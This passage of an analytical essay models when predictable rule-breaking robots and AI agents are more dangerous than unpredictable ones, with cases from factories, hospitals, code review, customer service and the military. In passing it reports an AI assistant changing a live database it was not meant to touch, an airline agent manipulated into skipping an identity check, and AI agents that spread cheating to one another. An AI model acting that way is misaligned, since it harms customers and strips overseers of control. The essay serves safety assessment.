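A partner who knows when the robot will deviate guards only on those occasions, so the average loss per encounter is pg. If the partner knows only how often the robot deviates, they can guard every time, for a loss of g, or never, for an average loss of pL. With the better choice, the average loss is the smaller of g and pL.

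For Robot D, p is 0.1. If L is 100 and g is 20, a driver who can see the battery level pays an average of 2 per crossing. A driver who can't see it does best by never braking, and pays 10. Other values of p give:

| Share of encounters with a deviation (p) | Cost with foresight | Cost without foresight | What foresight is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **0.1** | 2 | 10 | 8 |
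| **0.2** | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| **0.5** | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| **1** | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Foresight is most valuable when p = g/L, which is 0.2 here. Below that point its value is p(L − g), which rises with p. Above it, its value is g(1 − p), which falls as p rises. At the peak, always braking and never braking have the same expected loss, so a driver without a warning has no good option. Robot B's p is 1, so a driver who knows this brakes every time and would gain nothing from a warning light.

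Weather forecasters use the same model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* applies it to people deciding whether to protect themselves against bad weather, and extends it to forecasts that are sometimes wrong. When p = g/L, a yes-or-no forecast achieves a share of a perfect forecast's saving equal to its hit rate minus its false alarm rate. When p and g/L differ, the share is smaller. If a faulty battery light came on before 80% of Robot D's failures but also at 10% of the other crossings, it would reduce the driver's average cost from 10 to 5.4, while a perfect light would reduce it to 2.

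Richardson also cites estimates of g/L from real decisions, such as 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft. If these are typical, foresight is often worth most for fairly rare events.

The comparison between Robots B and D depends heavily on the model's assumption that a partner without foresight at least knows p. Suppose that a collision causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. Drivers who know both robots should then brake at every crossing for either one, losing 20 each time. These drivers never lose more with Robot D than with Robot B, because they can always treat D as if it were B. But a driver who thinks that Robot D fails at only 1% of crossings expects to lose 10 per crossing by not braking. That is less than 20, so the driver doesn't brake, and actually loses 100 per crossing on average. Robot D is therefore more dangerous than Robot B only for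 people who underestimate its failure rate, or who know the risk and still fail to brake. Both are realistic, since a steady rate of failure can make busy people complacent.

### When is the predictable violator worse?

A norm violation can do harm that guarding doesn't prevent. For example, drivers who brake in time may still conclude that nobody enforces the rules. If this harm is h per violation, a predictable violator causes a loss of p(g + h) per encounter.

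An unpredictable agent that breaks the same norm equally often also causes the remaining harm, so the predictable one still costs less or the same. The order can reverse only if the unpredictable agent breaks the norm less often. Take an agent that deviates just as often but always within the rules, as Robot C does with its choice of lane, and suppose that its deviations would cost an unprepared partner just as much. The predictable violator is worse than this agent when

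p(g + h) > the smaller of g and pL

With L = 100 and g = 20, h must be above 80 if both agents deviate in 10% of encounters, but only above 20 if they deviate in half of them. If they deviate every time, any remaining harm is enough.

Bystanders are a common source of remaining harm, because a visitor may not know, as a teammate may, that Robot B never yields. If a share b of the people Robot B meets are unprepared, the average loss per violation is b(L − g) higher than it would be if everyone knew. When one person in ten is a visitor, Robot B's average loss per crossing rises from 20 to 28. If a collision causes a loss of 1,000, the average rises from 20 to 118, and most of that comes from visitors, whom the robot's regularity doesn't protect.

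### When can people use what they foresee?

Foresight helps only if people have time to react and the power to intervene. If braking prevents only half of the loss, because the driver sees the warning late or has weak brakes, then with the original numbers for Robot D, foresight is worth 3 per crossing instead of 8. If braking prevents only a fifth of the loss, it prevents no more loss than it causes, and foresight is worth nothing. Foresight is also worth nothing when no guard is possible, because the partner loses pL either way. For example, a passenger who has no controls but knows exactly when a driverless car will brake too late will dread the failure without being able to prevent it.

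Predicting an agent's deviations is also worthless if preventing each one costs 20 and undoing it afterwards costs only 5. But people can only undo what they notice. They may notice a surprising action immediately, while a familiar violation can continue for months before anyone thinks of reversing it.

Opponents change the model more fundamentally, because they can choose when to meet the agent. Unpredictability can help against them, but only in the right proportions. Suppose a security robot can guard only one of two gates, and an intruder who gets through does 3 units of damage at the main gate or 1 at the side gate. If the robot always guards the main gate, the intruder uses the side gate and does 1 unit. If it picks a gate at random with equal chances, the intruder does best at the main gate and averages 1.5. If it guards the main gate three-quarters of the time, the intruder averages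 0.75 at either gate.

The robot's human colleagues could carry a secret copy of its schedule, which would let them predict its behavior while keeping it unpredictable to the intruder.

These conditions lead to different judgements in different workplaces:

| Setting | Time to react | Can people undo the harm? | Who lacks a teammate's knowledge? | Likely greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared factory cell** | Often under a second | Rarely | Temporary and new workers | Unpredictable movement |
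| **Hospital ward** | Seconds to minutes | Sometimes | Patients, visitors and new staff | Unpredictability for busy staff; violations for patients |
| **Reviewed code** | Hours or days | Usually, before release | The software's users | A consistent violation that reviewers miss |
| **Unattended customer service** | Usually none | Often, if it is only money | Nearly every customer | Violations, predictable or not |
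| **Military team** | Often seconds | Rarely | Civilians and other units | Unpredictability to allies, predictability to enemies |

### Factory cells

In a shared factory cell, people work within reach of a robot arm. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987), nine men watched an arm move back and forth and pressed an emergency button if it passed its target. The arm overshot three times in every 20 to 30 movements. At 15 cm per second, it went an average of 6 cm too far before it stopped. At 45 cm per second, it went 10.9 cm too far, even though the men reacted faster, in about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.4.

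These men were expecting the arm to overrun and had practised stopping it. Helander and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people pressed a button to raise an arm and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, but a slow response (two standard deviations above the average) would take 1.42 seconds. An arm moving at 25 cm per second, then the American speed limit for slow operation, would travel more than 35 cm in that time, and a worker programming a robot might have their face only 20 to 30 cm away.

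A worker has to foresee a robot's dangerous movements or have protection that doesn't depend on human reactions. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of 77 severe accidents in the United States, recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs and fingers.

Accident records support the view that workers are in most danger when they can't predict a robot's movements from its usual routine. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 46% during operation, in unusual jobs such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot. Some robots started up suddenly while people were close by.

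The robots were not necessarily the ones breaking norms. Lee and colleagues listed a person's access to a dangerous place or part as the direct cause of 148 of the accidents. That category doesn't separate workers who knowingly took a risk from those who thought a motionless robot was switched off. Knowing what the robot was about to do would have helped mainly the second group.

Newcomers are at a disadvantage here too. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 injury claims, including 98 from agency workers in manufacturing. They point out that temporary workers often don't know the workplace and lack safety training. About three-quarters of all the claims involved people working collaboratively with a robot, but we can't tell whether such work was riskier than other work near robots without knowing how many hours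 people spent on it.

### Hospital wards

Staff on a ward can usually step around a delivery robot, but this is a bigger burden when they are busy. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot in *Robots in organizations*. According to Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?*, staff in the hospital's post-natal unit had a better relationship with the robot than staff elsewhere. The post-natal staff faced fewer critical situations, had less need to multitask, and always had someone available to load the linen. In the model's terms, g was lower for them, so the same behaviour did less harm.

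The patients and staff on a ward also change constantly. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* describes a robot that patrolled a healthcare centre for two months and inspected rooms 7,656 times. Its use dropped noticeably when palliative patients and unfamiliar staff arrived, then recovered. The new staff may not have known what to expect of the robot, or the new patients may have needed it less.

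*New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of hospital robots, lists insufficient knowledge, poor fit with the workflow, and loss of control among the barriers to their use. All this evidence concerns acceptance and use, not injuries, so the judgement about danger rests more on the model. A nurse who knows that a robot always blocks a certain doorway can easily take another route. The robot's predictability does very little for a patient with a walking frame, who may have no other route and will probably go home before learning how the robot behaves.

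### Reviewed code and unattended customer service

A team that reviews an agent's code before using it has time to react, can reject any change and can usually restore an earlier version. If the agent's mistakes vary, they waste the reviewers' time, but reviewers are likely to notice some of them and become suspicious. A mistake the agent always makes in the same way may get through every review until someone recognises it, but it is then easier to deal with because the team can write an automatic test for it.

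The danger increases if the reviewer is another agent with the same blind spot. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 10% do. Regularity is a disadvantage here because the second review repeats the first one's errors.

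Review also protects people only if it happens before the agent acts. Replit's assistant was meant to help with code, but it changed a live database directly, so it belonged in a setting where people have little time to react and could lose a lot.

In unattended customer service, the customer can rarely guard against a mistake. Air Canada's customer, for example, had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. An agent's predictability doesn't protect customers who have no way to anticipate its errors, so the company should worry mainly about how often the agent breaks norms and how much harm results. A consistent error is easier to find in testing, but until the company finds it, every customer with the same question gets the same wrong answer.

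Fraudsters can exploit that consistency, as with the airline agent that skipped its identity check for a caller with a booking reference. Making the agent erratic would not solve the problem. If it skipped the check at random in 20% of calls, a fraudster who called ten times would have an 89% chance of getting through at least once. The company needs to enforce the check outside the agent, so that callers cannot get past it by manipulating the agent or by chance.

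### Military teams

Soldiers need to predict what their own machines will do, often within seconds, while keeping the enemy from doing the same. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the returning jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew could not have foreseen this and had no time to respond.

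An enemy who knew how such a system classified aircraft might exploit it, for example by imitating something it ignores. The gate example suggests a partial answer: vary the machine's behaviour in ways only its own side can anticipate. This works best for routes, timing and positions. Varying how a weapon distinguishes friends from enemies would endanger the people it is supposed to protect.

How well soldiers can predict a military machine's violations is also a poor measure of how dangerous they are. If a machine regularly breaks a rule that protects civilians, its own unit may learn to stay clear. But the civilians don't have the unit's knowledge and may have nowhere to go, so nearly all of the harm remains.

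### An assessment with separate scores

Because the relative danger of norm violation and unpredictability differs so much between settings, an assessor should score the two separately and combine the scores only for a particular workplace. The assessor should first agree the norms with everyone they affect, including people who never operate the agent. In the warehouse, that means visitors and cleaners as well as drivers. Before anyone sees the results, the group should settle when robots must yield and which exceptions it would accept.

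People who do the work may raise problems that a standard checklist leaves out. Lee and colleagues examined risk assessments for three industrial robot jobs. The assessments listed 27, 10 and 33 hazards but no psychological factors such as job stress, although the researchers believe that haste and heavy workloads contributed to many of the Korean accidents.

The assessor then runs the agent repeatedly in the same situations. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often the agent succeeds in every one of a set of repeated trials, without unwanted side effects. An agent with a random 10% chance of failing each trial will complete all five trials of a task only 59% of the time. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks, and always succeeds on the rest, will complete all five trials on 90% of tasks.

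Finding rare failures takes many trials or a deliberate search. 300 crossings without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating tests on difficult conditions, such as faulty tools, ambiguous instructions and corrupted memory. The assessor should report those results separately from the failure rate in ordinary use.

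In a sample of trials, the people beside the agent say what they expect it to do before each action. The assessor should score experienced teammates, newcomers and bystanders separately, because an average could hide one group's poor predictions. The assessor should also collect predictions for each type of task. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) carried expectations from their most recent experience of an AI into a new task, where it might be more or less reliable. A driver who correctly predicts a robot's behavior at crossings may be quite wrong about its behavior at a loading bay.

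The next step is to assess the consequences. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. A simple count would be misleading. Only six of the 1,076 Ohio claims (about 0.6%) were for permanent total disability, but they made up 49% of the total cost. Severity should include harm to people who never agreed to take part. Violations still count when a robot has avoided collisions only because drivers keep braking, so the assessor should also record how many dangerous actions someone stopped before they took effect.

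The assessor should not add the two scores together, because a good score on one could hide a bad score on the other. Robot B needs a new policy even if forecasts of its behavior improve. A robot that keeps every rule but startles people may only need a turn indicator.

Finally, the assessor repeats the tests after any change that could affect the results. According to Pan and colleagues, this includes changes to an agent's instructions, tools, workflow or underlying model. A change of teammates may matter too. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), one AI agent's admission of cheating could increase cheating by others, while an honest agent could reduce it. The messages had no effect on agents that had already decided whether to cheat. An agent that passed its tests alone might therefore behave differently as soon as it joins a new team.

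### Updates that break expectations

An update that reduces an agent's errors can still make it more dangerous to people who knew the old version. Suppose that Robot D has a battery light, and that drivers brake whenever it comes on. With the original costs, they lose an average of 2 per crossing. An update then halves the robot's failures to 5% of crossings, but the failures now occur when the floor is wet instead of when the battery is low, and the two never coincide. Drivers who haven't heard about the change still lose 2 by braking at the light, and they lose another 5 to unexpected failures, so their average loss rises from 2 to 7. Once they learn to brake on wet floors instead, it falls to 1.

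Bansal and colleagues tested this effect in experiments in which people labelled objects with the help of an AI system called Marvin. For each object, participants could accept Marvin's recommendation, which was initially right 80% of the time, or use a "compute" option, which always gave the right answer but had a cost. The option represented doing the work oneself. Participants did best if they learned which recommendations to distrust and used "compute" only for those.

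Partway through, some participants received a more accurate Marvin. The team's performance improved if Marvin still made errors in the same kinds of case, but if the errors were in different kinds, the team did worse than it would have with the old version, because people had to relearn when to distrust it.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old system's correct cases that the new system also gets right. The update to the doctor's AI system that fixed its errors on children but made five new ones on adults has a compatibility of 85/90, or 94%. An update that fixed only five of the errors on children and made no new ones would be just as accurate but fully compatible, and a doctor who still handled every child's case personally could use it safely.

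Developers can train for compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily than old ones. In simulations of three high-stakes uses, Bansal and colleagues showed that developers can adjust how much accuracy they give up for compatibility. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, found that tailoring an update to each user improved this trade-off by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. Tailoring helps because different users have seen the system handle different cases, so the same new error may contradict one person's experience and not another's.

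The disruption may be temporary. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes evidence that performance drops substantially after an update and returns to its earlier level as people revise their mental models. A serious accident could still happen in the meantime, and people don't always become more careful when they should. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

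A retest with only new participants would miss the problem, because they have no old habits to unlearn. The assessor should collect forecasts from people who knew the previous version, before and after telling them what has changed. The announcement works if their forecasts improve. Otherwise, the drivers need practice with the new robot before they meet it at a crossing.
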